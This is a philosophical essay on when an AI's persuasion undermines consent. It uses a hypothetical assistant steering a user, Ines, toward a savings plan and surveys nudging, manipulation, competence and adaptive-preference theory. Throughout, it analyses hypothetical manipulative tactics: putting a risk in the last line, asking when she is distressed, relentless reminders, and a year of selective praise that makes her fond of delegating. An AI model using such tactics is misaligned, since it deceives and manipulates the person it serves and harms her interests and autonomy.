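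Optimization could replace "intentional" in the four-part test, but not "illegitimate". A system rewarded for agreement may learn to explain good plans clearly, because people who understand a good plan often accept it. The message may tell Ines that she can withdraw her money within two days, and leave the risk to the last line, because both make her more likely to agree.

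## What would make an influence on consent legitimate?

Even without lying or threatening her, Ines's AI could get her to agree to its savings plan in several ways:

- **The contract.** Ines wrongly thinks the plan would lock up her money for years, so the AI shows her the clause that lets her withdraw it within two days.
- **The last line.** Ines skims long messages, so the AI mentions the risk of a loss at the very end.
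- **The bank statement.** The AI asks just after she has read a disappointing statement, because it predicts that she will be in the mood to agree.
- **The reminders.** The AI asks openly, every evening, until she gives in.
- **The photo.** Ines ignores financial warnings but opens anything with a picture of her granddaughter, so the AI puts one above a full account of the risks.

Hardly anyone would object to the contract. The other four are harder, and the main theories of legitimate influence disagree about them.

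### Three conditions from the debate on nudging

Most writers on nudging think it is permissible under certain conditions, and the debate has settled on three. *Transparency* requires that the person can see what is influencing her, though writers disagree about whether she must see the particular nudge, the general practice or the intention behind it. *Easy resistibility* requires that she can go against the nudge without much effort or special psychological skill. *Rationality* requires that the nudge neither disrupt her reasoning nor exploit an existing flaw in it. She should reach her decision in a fairly reliable way, not get it right by luck.

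The contract meets all three conditions. Putting the risk in the last line isn't transparent, since Ines doesn't know why it is there, and it exploits her skimming. The reminders are transparent, but by the tenth evening they are no longer easy to resist. The photo fails too, because Ines can't see why it is there and a picture of a child is no reason to read about funds. Yet it seems the least objectionable of the four, because it only gets her to read the risks.

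In *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, Kiener uses a similar case to argue that consent can be valid when an influence meets none of the conditions. Betty has early cervical cancer, which surgery would almost certainly cure. She refuses because she feels well and because, as a racist, she does not trust her black doctor. This much comes from real clinical practice. Kiener then imagines that Betty thinks white men from her religious community are almost infallible. Her doctor sends in a nurse who is one of them, and he tells her only to take the medical evidence seriously and make up her own mind.

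Betty doesn't know why this nurse came, she would believe nearly anything he said, and her trust in him is irrational. If she agreed to surgery because she thought he wanted her to, her consent might well be invalid. But suppose she looks at the evidence, realises she has been stubborn, and agrees because the operation will cure her. Kiener thinks this consent is valid, because the nurse's influence ended once she started to consider the evidence.

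A second case is meant to show that an influence can meet all three conditions and still invalidate consent. Alan says publicly that everyone has a duty to volunteer for medical research, but he has never done so because he hates medical procedures. Carl, a researcher with a grudge against him, arranges to appear on the same live television show and asks him, in front of the audience, to join a trial. Alan sees what Carl is doing and, as an experienced guest, could easily dodge the question, but he is tired and agrees. Kiener thinks Alan's consent is invalid because Carl set a trap, cut short Alan's chance to think and broke a researcher's duty not to sabotage a volunteer's decision.

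Kiener offers these as test cases, not proofs, and Betty's is the more convincing. A defender of the three conditions could say that Carl's influence was not transparent, because Alan learned of the plan only once he was on air. If Carl had been asking for a museum donation, many people would say that Alan had simply agreed to it. Kiener accepts that such consent might count as voluntary outside medicine, so the verdict depends on Carl being a medical researcher.

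### Could the asker justify it to her?

Kiener proposes instead that a nudge invalidates consent if and only if the person seeking consent could not justify it to the person giving it. The consenter can ask, "Why is it permissible for you to obtain consent from me in this way?" A good answer must respect what she, in particular, is entitled to expect from the person seeking her consent; the influence doing some good overall is not enough. That person need not give the answer, but one must be available.

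For medicine, Kiener spells this out in three principles:

- **Trusted Partner.** The professional must not abuse a position of power, and must act only in ways that the patient would have no good reason to resent if she learned of them.
- **Equal Moral Standing.** The professional must respect the patient's right to form, revise and pursue her own idea of a good life.
- **Assisted Decision-Making.** The professional may help the patient to decide but must not illegitimately control her decision.

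Each principle replaces one of the old conditions. Hidden influence is acceptable if the asker could reveal it without giving the person cause for resentment. A flaw in the person's reasoning matters most if the asker introduced it or used it to serve other people's ends at the person's expense. How easily the person can resist an influence becomes a rough sign of control, since influences that are hard to resist are often, but not always, illegitimate.

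The word "illegitimately" in the third principle brings back the worry about circularity, but Kiener also gives examples of illegitimate control, including penalising a refusal, shaming or distracting someone, exploiting her tiredness or anxiety, and working on her unconscious tendencies. These examples are more useful to a designer than the word alone. They cover the bank statement if Ines is upset when she reads it, and the last line if the AI puts the risk there so that she will miss it.

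The first principle also suggests a practical test. Suppose the AI had to explain each choice it made. Ines would rightly be angry if it said, "I put the risk at the end because I expected you to stop reading before you reached it." "I added the photo because you never open my warnings" might embarrass her, but she would have little to resent. The test still requires us to judge which resentment is justified, since some people would resent the photo too.

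An asker cannot justify an influence to someone merely by showing that it fits her beliefs. Kiener considers a doctor who wants to harm a patient and plays up the patient's fear that governments use vaccines to injure people. The patient already half believes this, so from his point of view the doctor has given him a good reason to refuse. Kiener argues that the influence is still unjustifiable, because the doctor has a duty to help the patient decide and has instead reinforced a false belief. Similarly, an AI could not excuse its influence on Ines by showing that it had only appealed to what she already thought.

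### Wrongs, disqualification and best interests

The philosopher David Owens has a simpler test, on which an influence invalidates consent when the recipient wrongs the consenter by using it. This explains why Alan's consent is invalid if Carl owed him a duty not to sabotage his decision. But the test seems too broad if it includes every wrong someone commits while asking. In Dougherty's variant of the nightclub case, the customer has promised the owner never to pressure him, even by legitimate means. The customer breaks this promise and wrongs the owner by threatening to take his business elsewhere, but the owner's consent is still valid. Similarly, if the AI has promised never to discuss money on Sundays and then sends Ines a fair and complete message about money on a Sunday, she can complain about the broken promise, but her consent is still valid.

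Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century jurist, thought that a recipient of consent could *disqualify* himself. In Kiener's reading, a recipient does this by breaking a norm that defines the role in which he receives consent. Carl disqualifies himself by breaking the rules of medical research while acting as a researcher. Pufendorf's test handles the Sunday promise more easily, because a ban on Sunday messages isn't part of what makes something a financial assistant. But we can't apply the test until we know what the role is.

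Gorin and colleagues instead judge medical nudges by whether they serve the patient's best interests, at least when open conversation can't correct her biases. They measure those interests by an ethical and professional standard rather than by her preferences. If the fund really is best for Ines, and she can't be reasoned out of her dislike of funds, a similar view for finance would allow the last line, the bank statement and perhaps even the reminders.

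Kiener tests the best-interests view with another vaccine case. A woman refuses a vaccine because she believes conspiracy theories, and her doctor asks whether anti-vaccine propaganda might be a Russian or Chinese attempt to weaken Americans' health. She looks shocked and eventually agrees to be vaccinated. In one version, the question makes her see that her way of thinking could support almost any conclusion, so she drops the theories and agrees for medical reasons. In the other, she adopts the new conspiracy theory, the doctor encourages it, and she agrees to foil the Russians.

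The vaccine is equally good for the woman in both versions, so the best-interests view appears to permit both. Kiener thinks her consent is valid only in the first, because in the second she acts on a false belief the doctor gave her. This seems right about consent, though a defender of best interests could say that a doctor may sometimes protect a patient without her valid consent. That would be a case for overriding the consent rule, and her consent would still be invalid.

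Kiener also points out that some nudges help people think. A doctor can speak slowly and calmly to an anxious patient, or encourage her to wait a few days before deciding. An AI could easily do both, so it would be odd for it to steer Ines on the ground that reasoning with her had failed without trying them first.

### What counts as manipulation?

Another view is that an influence is illegitimate if it is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups most theories of manipulation into three families.

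The first account is that manipulation *bypasses reason*. Taken literally, this covers little besides hypnosis and the sort of subliminal advertising that probably doesn't work. A popular looser version defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily detect. Another version counts any non-rational influence, but that would include dressing up for a job interview. Massimo Renzo's more recent account is that manipulators use a person's reasoning rather than bypass it, by arranging things so that she fails to respond properly to the reasons she has.

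On the second view, manipulation is *trickery*. A manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or attention to the wrong things. Writers disagree about whether the state must actually be faulty or whether the manipulator must only think it is. The first version is easier to apply to an AI that may have no opinion on the matter.

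On the third account, manipulation is *pressure* that falls short of coercion, as when a patient takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. Most writers who discuss pressure think it is only one kind of manipulation.

The table applies these theories and Kiener's test to the AI's five approaches. For the first family it uses the hidden-influence version.

| How the AI gets the yes | Three nudging conditions | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Justifiable to Ines |
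|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contract | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The last line | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed | Ruled out |
| The bank statement | Ruled out | Ruled out | Unclear | Allowed | Ruled out |
| The reminders | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out | Probably ruled out |
| The photo | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

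The bank statement case is unclear on the trickery view because Ines's dismay may be appropriate. Her savings are earning almost nothing, and a friend who wanted her to face this might choose the same moment. Whether the AI has tricked her depends on whether her dismay makes her give the interest rate more weight than it deserves.

None of the three theories of manipulation rules out both the last line and the reminders, which is why some philosophers combine them. Robert Noggle argues that trickery and pressure both work by causing mistakes, because a person who gives in to pressure acts against her own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation has a definition. He thinks influences resemble the clearest cases of manipulation to different degrees, with no sharp boundary. He also thinks manipulation isn't typically bad. For example, people manipulate each other all the time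 to smooth over awkward moments.

Michael Klenk thinks that to manipulate someone is to influence her without caring whether the method reveals reasons for her to do what one wants. Suppose the AI shows Ines the contract only because it predicts that this will get a yes, and it would have used a misleading picture just as readily. On Klenk's theory, it seems to be manipulating her, even though the contract gives her a good reason to say yes. That may be a fair description of the AI, but it is hard to believe that her consent is invalid, because she learned something true and relevant, and it changed her mind. The theory does explain why we shouldn't trust such a system with the next request.

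The AI isn't entitled to hide a risk by putting it last in its message just because some fact has to come last. Defenders of nudging sometimes argue that choosing the order of facts can't be manipulative, since they have to come in some order. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man travelling to a job interview on a packed underground train, who is bound to bump into people but isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes.

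Even a perfect definition of manipulation would not settle when consent is valid. DeGrazia and Millum accepted as valid the consent of the cancer patient whom a young doctor had charmed into chemotherapy. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, so we would also need to know what rights the person has against whoever is influencing her. Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of the relationship between the two people, and those terms vary.

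### What role does the AI have?

Kiener's principles come from what patients may expect of medical staff, and he says that other settings may need different ones. A sale, for example, would need principles that govern contracting parties. No one can therefore apply his account to Ines's AI without first deciding what sort of relationship it has with her.

If the AI is a salesman, it may choose a good moment to ask, because Ines would know it wanted a sale and could discount what it said. If it is an adviser, she can expect it to put her interests first and to tell her about the risk in a way she will notice. If it is an appliance, it owes her nothing, and any complaint she has is against the company that made it.

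The adviser seems the closest match. Kiener bases the duty of a trusted partner on the fact that a patient can't monitor or control everything her doctor does. Ines can't check most of her AI's work either. A chatbot on a fund company's website, which knows nothing about her and is obviously there to sell funds, has a weaker duty of this kind.

However, the same AI may have several roles in one conversation. It could compare funds as an adviser, then recommend one that pays its maker a commission, and then ask for authority to buy it. If the maker could choose which role applied by calling the product a "shopping assistant" in its terms of service, the principles would not protect users. It would be better to determine the role by what the AI has access to and what the company has led Ines to expect.

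A defender of the AI might say that it can't be serving someone else's ends, because Ines herself told it to get a good return. Renzo has an answer to a similar defence of manipulating people for their own good. Someone who manipulates a friend into achieving the friend's own goal is still imposing an end, because he doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Ines wants a good return, but she also wants to sleep at night, and how to balance the two is her decision. (A test of single requests would also miss an AI that gradually changed what she wanted over several years.)

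### When a company gets the permission

So far, the AI that persuades Ines has also acted on her answer, but often someone else will receive the permission. Suppose the AI uses the last line to get Ines to let a fund company, which has never spoken to her, hold her savings and charge a yearly fee.

Philosophers have studied this kind of problem mainly for threats. Enoch (2024) compares three payments in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*. In the first case, a thug threatens to beat a man up unless the man pays him, and the man pays. In the second, the thug demands that the man pay a bystander instead, and he does. In the third, the thug threatens the man without demanding anything, and the man hires a bodyguard. The threat causes all three payments, but the bodyguard is surely entitled to his fee, which is hard to explain if coercion simply cancels consent.

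Enoch thinks the puzzle matters because people often consent against a background of injustice. If any wrong in the background invalidated consent, almost no real-world consent would be valid. AI raises a similar worry. Search engines and assistants shape what people know before they sign agreements, and it would be absurd if every improper influence voided those agreements.

Millum thinks that an illegitimate and controlling threat invalidates consent, no matter who makes the threat. He imagines a thug who forces a woman to give $500 to a third person, who innocently puts it in his mattress. When she is safe and asks for it back, he clearly ought to return it. He did nothing wrong by taking it, but it never became his. If he has already spent it, Millum is less sure that he must repay her, because both of them are then victims of the thug. If steering can be controlling in the same way,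 the fund company should return Ines's savings when it learns what happened, even if it acted in good faith. Whether it must also refund its fees is less clear.

Owens's account covers misrepresentation as well as threats, so it applies more directly to an AI that misleads someone. He thinks that a third party's wrong can invalidate a promise only if the person receiving the promise was responsible for the wrong or knew about it beforehand, and that the same holds for consent. Ines's consent would then be valid if the fund company knew nothing of the AI's methods.

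Kiener agrees that validity depends on the recipient's conduct but thinks Owens is too lenient on careless recipients. In his example, a woman's uncle forces her to offer a kidney to her cousin. The surgeon doesn't know this, but he should have noticed. Hospital policy would have let him declare her an incompatible donor without telling the family why. Owens's view implies that her consent is valid, which Kiener finds unacceptable because the surgeon could have freed her without an unreasonable burden.

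Kiener identifies three ways in which a recipient can invalidate coerced consent:

- **Exerting the coercion.** The recipient makes the threat or works with the person who does.
- **Exploiting it.** A tattooist whose customer needs a tattoo to escape a beating charges her five times the usual price. Her consent to the tattoo is valid, but her consent to the price is not.
- **Helping it succeed.** The tattooist could get the thug to back down with one phone call, but refuses to make it.

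Kiener writes only about severe threats, but the list is useful for persuasion too. A company that trained the AI to get agreement, or paid for it to do so, is not an innocent third party. A company that had no part in the training may notice that customers who come through this AI cancel unusually often once they have read the terms. It could then send each new customer a short, plain message asking her to confirm. This takes little effort, so a company that doesn't do it is in much the same position as the surgeon.

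Kiener's account has more trouble when the recipient has no contact with the victim before acting. In one case, someone receives an envelope containing a stranger's online banking password and a video of the stranger, who has since escaped, writing it down at gunpoint. The recipient may not log in, although he has done nothing to her yet. Kiener replies that logging in would itself complete the coercion and thereby invalidate the consent. He compares this to King Midas's food, which became gold and inedible at the same moment, but was inedible because it was gold. The explanation is ingenious but a little strained. It seems more natural to say, as Millum would, that the consent was invalid from the start.

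Enoch objects more generally to saying that consent can be valid towards one recipient and invalid towards another. Unless we can explain why the bodyguard and the thug differ, this only restates the puzzle. He suggests that people always consent to one thing *rather than another*, never to something on its own. The man agrees to pay the bodyguard rather than face the thug alone, but he has not agreed to pay the thug rather than keep his money and be left in peace.

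If consent works like this, an AI can affect what someone permits by choosing which alternatives to compare. Ines may have agreed to the fund rather than leaving all her savings at almost no interest for years, but she was never asked to choose between the fund and keeping the roof money in cash until spring. To know what she has permitted, a fund company would need to know which alternatives the AI gave her.

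All these accounts depend on whether there is a wrongful influence, but sometimes the pressure exists only in the consenter's mind. Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, argues that consent is invalid if a person gives it because she thinks she would, or might, otherwise suffer an illegitimate penalty, even if nobody intends to impose one. So if Ines signs because she fears the AI will stop paying her bills, and stopping would wrong her, her consent to the fund company is invalid, even if the company doesn't know about her fear and the AI has no such plan. Dougherty admits that this is hard on recipients who act in good faith. But it gives companies a reason to make sure people know they won't be penalized for refusing.

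### Consent that is only partly valid

On all these views, Ines's consent must be either valid or invalid. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) argue in *Consenting Under Coercion* that consent can be partly valid. On the usual picture, valid consent removes the recipient's duty and invalid consent leaves it unchanged. They think that a victim of severe coercion by a third party can sometimes weaken the duty by consenting, but not remove it. The recipient may then act only if he has another reason strong enough to outweigh what is left of the duty.

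Bajaj and Tomlin apply this to a case adapted from Dougherty, in which a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. She doesn't mind which she loses, and she asks the bystander to smash the teapot. Dougherty thinks her sincere request is valid consent. Bajaj and Tomlin think it is partly valid consent, which weakens the bystander's duty not to smash the teapot. They think the request also gives him a reason to smash it, because honouring her choice respects the control she has left. If she had only said, "Smash it if you want, I don't care," he would have her partly valid consent but no compelling reason to act, and he should leave the teapot alone.

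This view explains why something can still be wrong when the recipient of consent has done his best. If a woman gets a tattoo to escape a beating, the tattooist may be right to go ahead, but it would be odd to call the tattoo fully consensual. Bajaj and Tomlin would say that he wrongs her, though permissibly, and should regret it. Others may find it hard to accept that he wrongs her by doing exactly what she asked.

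Partial validity also seems suited to persuasion because persuasion comes in degrees. A slightly slanted message could leave Ines's consent almost fully valid, while a month of reminders could leave it barely valid. No one would have to find the exact point at which steering destroys consent, but someone would have to judge how much each kind of steering weakens it and how good a reason the fund company needs to make up for the lost validity.

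If the plan's benefit to Ines could be that reason, the best-interests view would return in a weaker form, with the benefit adding to her yes rather than replacing it. The company would then have to show that the plan was good for her, and the roof makes that doubtful. The company might instead point to her request, if she wrote, "Please invest my savings." But Bajaj and Tomlin count a request as a further reason only if nobody coerced the person into making it. By the same logic, if the AI steered Ines into writing that sentence, her request can't make up for what the steering took away from her consent.

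## What if the AI has changed the person's abilities or preferences?

The bank statement, the last line and the reminders all influence Ines as she is when the AI asks. A household AI that stays with her for years could also change her before it asks. It might take over so much of her thinking about money that she can no longer judge a plan without it, in which case she may not meet the competence condition. Or it might make her like handing decisions over more than she used to. This second change is harder to match to one of the conditions, because Ines could be informed, free from pressure and competent, and still want the plan only because the AI had spent a year making her want it.

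### Competent for this decision

Doctors once treated competence as something a patient either had or lacked altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes the view that replaced this in medicine, on which a person is competent to make a particular decision at a particular time. A drug may leave a patient too confused to decide in the morning, and by the afternoon she can decide perfectly well. Four abilities matter most:

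- **Understanding.** The person can grasp the basic facts. Ines must be able to say what the AI would do with her savings.
- **Appreciation.** She believes that the facts apply to her. One confused patient could repeat her surgeons' warning that her gangrenous feet might kill her, but went on talking about what she would do when they healed.
- **Reasoning.** She can weigh risks against benefits and work out what would follow from each option.
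- **Expressing a choice.** She can tell others what she has decided, which some stroke patients cannot do even though their minds are clear.

These abilities come in degrees, but a person must be judged either competent or not, because somebody must have the final say. Most ordinary adults have to pass the test most of the time, or it would take away decisions that everyone agrees are theirs. Competence depends on how a person decides rather than what they decide, so someone who refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons can be fully competent.

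Philosophers disagree about whether the threshold for competence should rise with the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cooking student who makes an omelette successfully nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same whether failure means eating scrambled eggs for breakfast or losing a place at chef school, and critics say that competence doesn't change with the stakes either. Defenders of a rising threshold reply that it is meant to balance people's freedom against their protection, as well as measure their ability, so we can reasonably require a lower chance of error when errors would do more harm.

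The reply seems right, but it can't justify a threshold that rises very steeply with the stakes. Suppose Ines gets one money decision in ten wrong and loses the whole stake each time. Her mistakes cost her an average of $2 per decision when $20 is at stake and $2,000 when $20,000 is. To keep the average loss at $2 with $20,000 at stake, she could be wrong only once in ten thousand decisions. Nobody is that reliable, so if the threshold rose in proportion to the stakes, no one would count as competent to buy a house.

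Some defenders also require more competence to refuse a safe, life-saving treatment than to accept it. An AI whose task goes better if the person agrees should not apply this rule itself, because it could accept Ines's agreement at once and doubt her competence whenever she refused. In the decision about her savings, agreeing is the riskier choice, so any higher threshold should apply to agreeing.

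### Passing the test at eleven at night

Doctors use these tests mainly to find the effects of dementia, delusion, brain damage or immaturity, and Ines has none of these conditions. Suppose the AI asks her at eleven at night, a week after a friend's funeral. She can repeat the terms, knows the money is hers, can list the advantages and risks, and says yes, so she passes on all four counts. But she may have agreed because she was too tired to argue, or because the AI was the only one she had talked to all day.

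Psychiatrists face a similar problem when illness may have changed what a patient wants. In several studies, depressed patients did about as well as other people on the usual tests of capacity to consent, although critics think that someone who has stopped caring what happens to her will weigh risks differently. Ten young women with anorexia also scored about as well as healthy people, but most still intended to keep losing weight. Some said that being thin mattered more to them than their families or their lives. Adding a test of emotions would be hard because emotions improve many decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has a principled way to separate the good emotional influences from the bad without first judging the decision itself.

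Scott Kim's proposed addition comes closer to covering Ines's case. He would ask whether the values behind a decision are out of character and, if so, whether they appeared with a mental disorder or an event connected with illness. Ines's daughter might well say that it is out of character for Ines to hand over her savings. But a year with a persuasive assistant isn't an illness, so Ines would still pass. An assessor could widen the test to cover values that came from an AI, but the assessor would then have to decide which of the AI's influences were harmful.

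Good clinical practice is to assess people under the conditions most favourable to them. An AI that can predict when Ines will be tired can instead ask for her consent when she is closest to being unable to give it, without having to make her incompetent. It could use the same predictions to ask when she thinks most clearly, so it has no excuse for asking at any other time.

### Relying on the AI's judgement

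People rely on accountants and spouses without becoming incompetent. A man who cannot read a balance sheet can still notice that his accountant's advice keeps losing him money, and can ask someone else. Ines's position is worse if she has lost the ability or the habit of noticing bad advice or asking someone else. Some of the conversations Sharma and colleagues examined suggest that a few users are already close to this.

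*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that people who leave a kind of thinking to AI will find it harder and less comfortable to do that thinking themselves again. In advanced cases, it predicts, they will experience their dependence as a preference, which it calls "preference inversion". *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a related risk, that an AI may serve a person's stated goal while reducing her ability to revise it. These are theoretical arguments, not measurements. If they are right, there is little point in asking Ines whether she wants to manage her own money again, because she would sincerely say no.

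There is also a good case that AI can make people more competent. DeGrazia and Millum describe a woman with moderate dementia who forgot her doctor's explanation within thirty seconds. An AI could keep the treatments and their risks on a screen in front of her and remind her of what she said an hour ago. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease can still value things, even though they can no longer work out how to get them, and that others should help them pursue what they value. Needing glasses to read a consent form doesn't make a patient incompetent. If we should assess people under the most favourable conditions, those conditions could include help from an AI.

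It matters, though, whether the helper is also the one asking for consent. An AI could determine a forgetful woman's answer by choosing which of her earlier remarks to repeat to her. The ability to follow the decision seems to be hers if she could do it with help from her daughter, a nurse or a different AI. But if she needs the asker to explain it, she may only be able to repeat what the asker thinks.

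### Preferences that somebody else shaped

Now suppose that Ines's abilities are intact. The AI waits a year before asking for authority over her savings, and during that year it makes her like delegating more. It then asks at ten on a Saturday morning, in plain words, with the risk first. She says yes, and she would have said yes to all 20 presentations.

In the earlier model, a yes was good evidence when a person would give the same answer to every presentation. Here it shows only that the AI did its work earlier. The AI may even have changed whether the plan suits her. One reason against it was that she would lie awake whenever a fund lost value, and perhaps she no longer would. (She still needs the money for the roof.)

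Philosophers have discussed such cases as *adaptive preferences*, which people form because some options are open to them and others are not. The standard example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides he doesn't want them. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) asks when consent based on such a preference loses its force. He excludes people who merely settle for second best. For example, a teenager who would love to be a composer but lacks the talent may sensibly study philosophy instead. Her preference is adaptive only if she comes to think she would choose philosophy even if she could write great music.

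This change is partly irrational, because she has learned nothing new about philosophy or music and has only found it less painful to want what she can have. But Enoch doesn't think this damages her consent, so a friend who takes her instruments with her permission hasn't stolen them.

Enoch thinks differently about a woman in a patriarchal community who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this and endorses the preference wholeheartedly. For Enoch, consent matters largely because it lets people live by their own commitments, and this commitment doesn't seem to be fully hers. Inner conflict can't be the reason, since she has none, and its absence may only show how deep the oppression goes. The content of her preference can't be the reason either, because another woman might make the same sacrifice out of love where nobody expected it. Like Wertheimer,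 Enoch doubts that a morally neutral test would work.

His own answer is that the preference is not fully autonomous because injustice towards her shaped it. The more serious the injustice and the larger its part in forming the preference, the weaker the consent. The injustice also has to shape the preference in the right way. If a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano and she comes to love playing it, that love is still her own.

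Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, offers a counterexample. A gay man in a violently homophobic society has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He can't defeat homophobia alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists, and over the years their shared work becomes part of what gives his life meaning. Oppression produced his preference for acting together, but it is hard to believe that this weakens his consent to anything he does with the group.

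Pettigrew also sees a threat of circularity. If a society gives people exactly the preferences it will go on to satisfy, whether it is oppressive depends partly on whether those preferences are of the bad kind. But on Enoch's view, whether they are of the bad kind depends on whether the society is oppressive. The same problem arises if an AI teaches Ines to like delegating and then takes on the tasks she delegates. If it did nothing else wrong, we can't say that it wronged her by shaping her preference until we know whether that kind of shaping is objectionable.

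### How the preference was formed

More recently, in his essay for the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew proposes that the mechanism that shaped a person's preferences matters. He adds a history to each of the essay's two opening cases. The host gives away the ornament because he always wants other people to have what they want. He became like this because his family punished him whenever he wanted something for himself, and having the preference was safer than faking it. The patient agrees to the risky operation because films, schools and her parents have all taught her that only a productive life has value. Pettigrew thinks the consent in both cases is genuine but less than fully effective.

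In the third case, Holt never wanted children but agrees to have one under pressure from a partner and from a society that penalises childless people. Bringing up the child changes Holt, who comes to see games that once seemed dull and repetitive as part of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to a second child, this consent is fully effective, even though the pressure on Holt was as unjust as the pressure on the other two.

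He argues that the difference is how much room each mechanism leaves for the person's own agency, and what resources it leaves her. Punishment leaves her little room to decide what to prefer. A one-sided education may leave her that room but take away the other ways of thinking she would need. Holt had to pay attention to the child, but could still decide what to make of the experience.

This explains the activist as well, since he came to value collective work by doing it. It is less clear how an outsider could apply it. A parent who can't undo the decision also has a strong motive to believe it was a good one, so what feels like attention may partly be rationalisation.

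### Three ways to make Ines fond of delegation

The AI could change Ines's preference by telling her facts about delegation, getting her to try it, or rewarding her for liking it.

Influence through facts is the easiest to defend. If the AI tells her how many hours she spends on bills and what other people have lost and gained by delegating, she has more to reason with. If it mentions only the successes for a year, she is closer to the patient who grew up hearing that only productive lives matter. Taylor denies in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that false beliefs or ignorance make a person's decisions less autonomous. Even if he is right, the AI's selection of facts could still invalidate her consent, because it might breach the duty to disclose or give the AI illegitimate control.

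Trying it is more like Holt's case. The AI might manage one small account for a month and let Ines watch. She might enjoy her free evenings, or hate not knowing where her money is. An experience can change people's preferences even when they didn't choose it. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and the researchers then assigned them a partner at random. After five minutes of messages with an AI, people were more willing to choose one in future, including those who had asked for a human. They may have learned that it was better than they expected, which would be a good reason to change their minds.

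But a trial can also change Ines's preference without teaching her anything. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more because they chose it, especially when their earlier preference was weak. An AI could use this by asking for a series of small permissions, each making the next seem more natural. The trial is also less like Holt's if the AI decides which days Ines sees, because Holt could hardly avoid noticing the bad nights.

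Reward is the most worrying way for an AI to change someone's preferences. Suppose the AI is warm and admiring whenever Ines hands it a task, and a little flat when she does the task herself. She may come to like delegating without learning anything about it. The host in Pettigrew's example faced punishment, which is much harsher, so Ines has more room to decide. But her wish for approval is as unrelated to the merits of delegating as his wish to protect himself was to the merits of generosity.

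In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) show that how much people want an AI can diverge from how much they enjoy it. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder, and 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth conversation. Yet people with the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and relied on the AI slightly more, by under 3 points, although they found it no more helpful. The study was about companionship rather than money. Still, a company could build such a system by accident, because developers usually train models on people's approval of short exchanges, and Kirk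 and colleagues found that early reactions overstate how much people will like this warmth later.

### Every preference comes from somewhere

Berzuk and colleagues worry about hidden influence that people experience as their own motivation. They argue that a user hasn't consented if the decision was never truly hers, however well informed she was. Taken literally, this would invalidate almost everyone's consent, because parents, friends and advertisements have shaped nearly everything we want. Enoch and Pettigrew both accept this, so neither objects to a preference merely because it has outside causes.

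The objection is stronger against the idea that approval is a bad way to form preferences. Parents praise children for sharing and scold them for hitting. Pettigrew imagines an unjust society in which girls get this ordinary upbringing, while boys are never criticized because people think men are naturally wise. The women end up with better values than the men, and it would be strange to discount the women's consent. So approval can't always weaken consent. Parents don't usually teach a child to share so that she will later consent to something they want. Approval seems more worrying when it comes mostly from one source, when the person has little else to judge by, and when that source will later need her permission.

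Whether consent is valid after someone's preferences have been changed depends on more than the purpose of the change. Suppose a man who sells boats takes a friend sailing every weekend for a year because he hopes to sell her one. She comes to love sailing, in bad weather as well as good, and buys a boat. He planned all of it, but her consent to the sale seems valid because she found out for herself what sailing is like. Her consent would seem weaker if she had hardly sailed at all and wanted the boat because he was charming whenever she talked about buying it.

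Both theories started from social injustice, but Enoch's extends fairly easily to a household AI. He doesn't assume that injustice has to be political, and he says that if someone had lied to the teenager about her musical talent, her consent to giving up her instruments might not have its full force. But the injustice must be something other than the damage to her autonomy, or the theory would be circular. A lie to Ines would count as an injustice, but a year of selective praise would count only if the AI owed her something better, as an adviser surely does and a salesman perhaps doesn't.

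Pettigrew writes about unjust social pressure and sets aside other kinds. His explanation still seems to apply to a single adviser, who can also leave a person too little room or too few resources, though most can't because their clients go home and hear other opinions. An AI that summarises Ines's letters, picks her news and compares her options is much closer to what Pettigrew calls an information environment. Her daughter's weekly visits might protect her consent more than any rewording of the request.

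To find out which of these things happened, someone would have to examine how the AI talked about delegation during the year before it asked. The records may well exist. But an auditor who checked only the Saturday request would see that its first line stated the risk, and would have no reason to look further back.

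## Can earlier, predicted or later agreement stand in for consent?

Someone defending the AI that spent a year making Ines fond of delegation could appeal to more than the yes she gave that Saturday. Perhaps she had agreed beforehand to let it influence her, or would have agreed to the plan anyway, or approves of it now.

### Agreeing to be influenced

*Second-order consent* is consent to being influenced in a certain way when making a later decision. Martin Wilkinson, who teaches politics at the University of Auckland, took eight years to join a pension scheme and would have welcomed automatic enrolment. He thinks manipulation may not be wrong at all if its target agrees to it, though this doesn't apply to people who never agreed or never noticed. If Ines had told her AI to remind her every evening until she dealt with her savings, she could hardly object to the tenth reminder.

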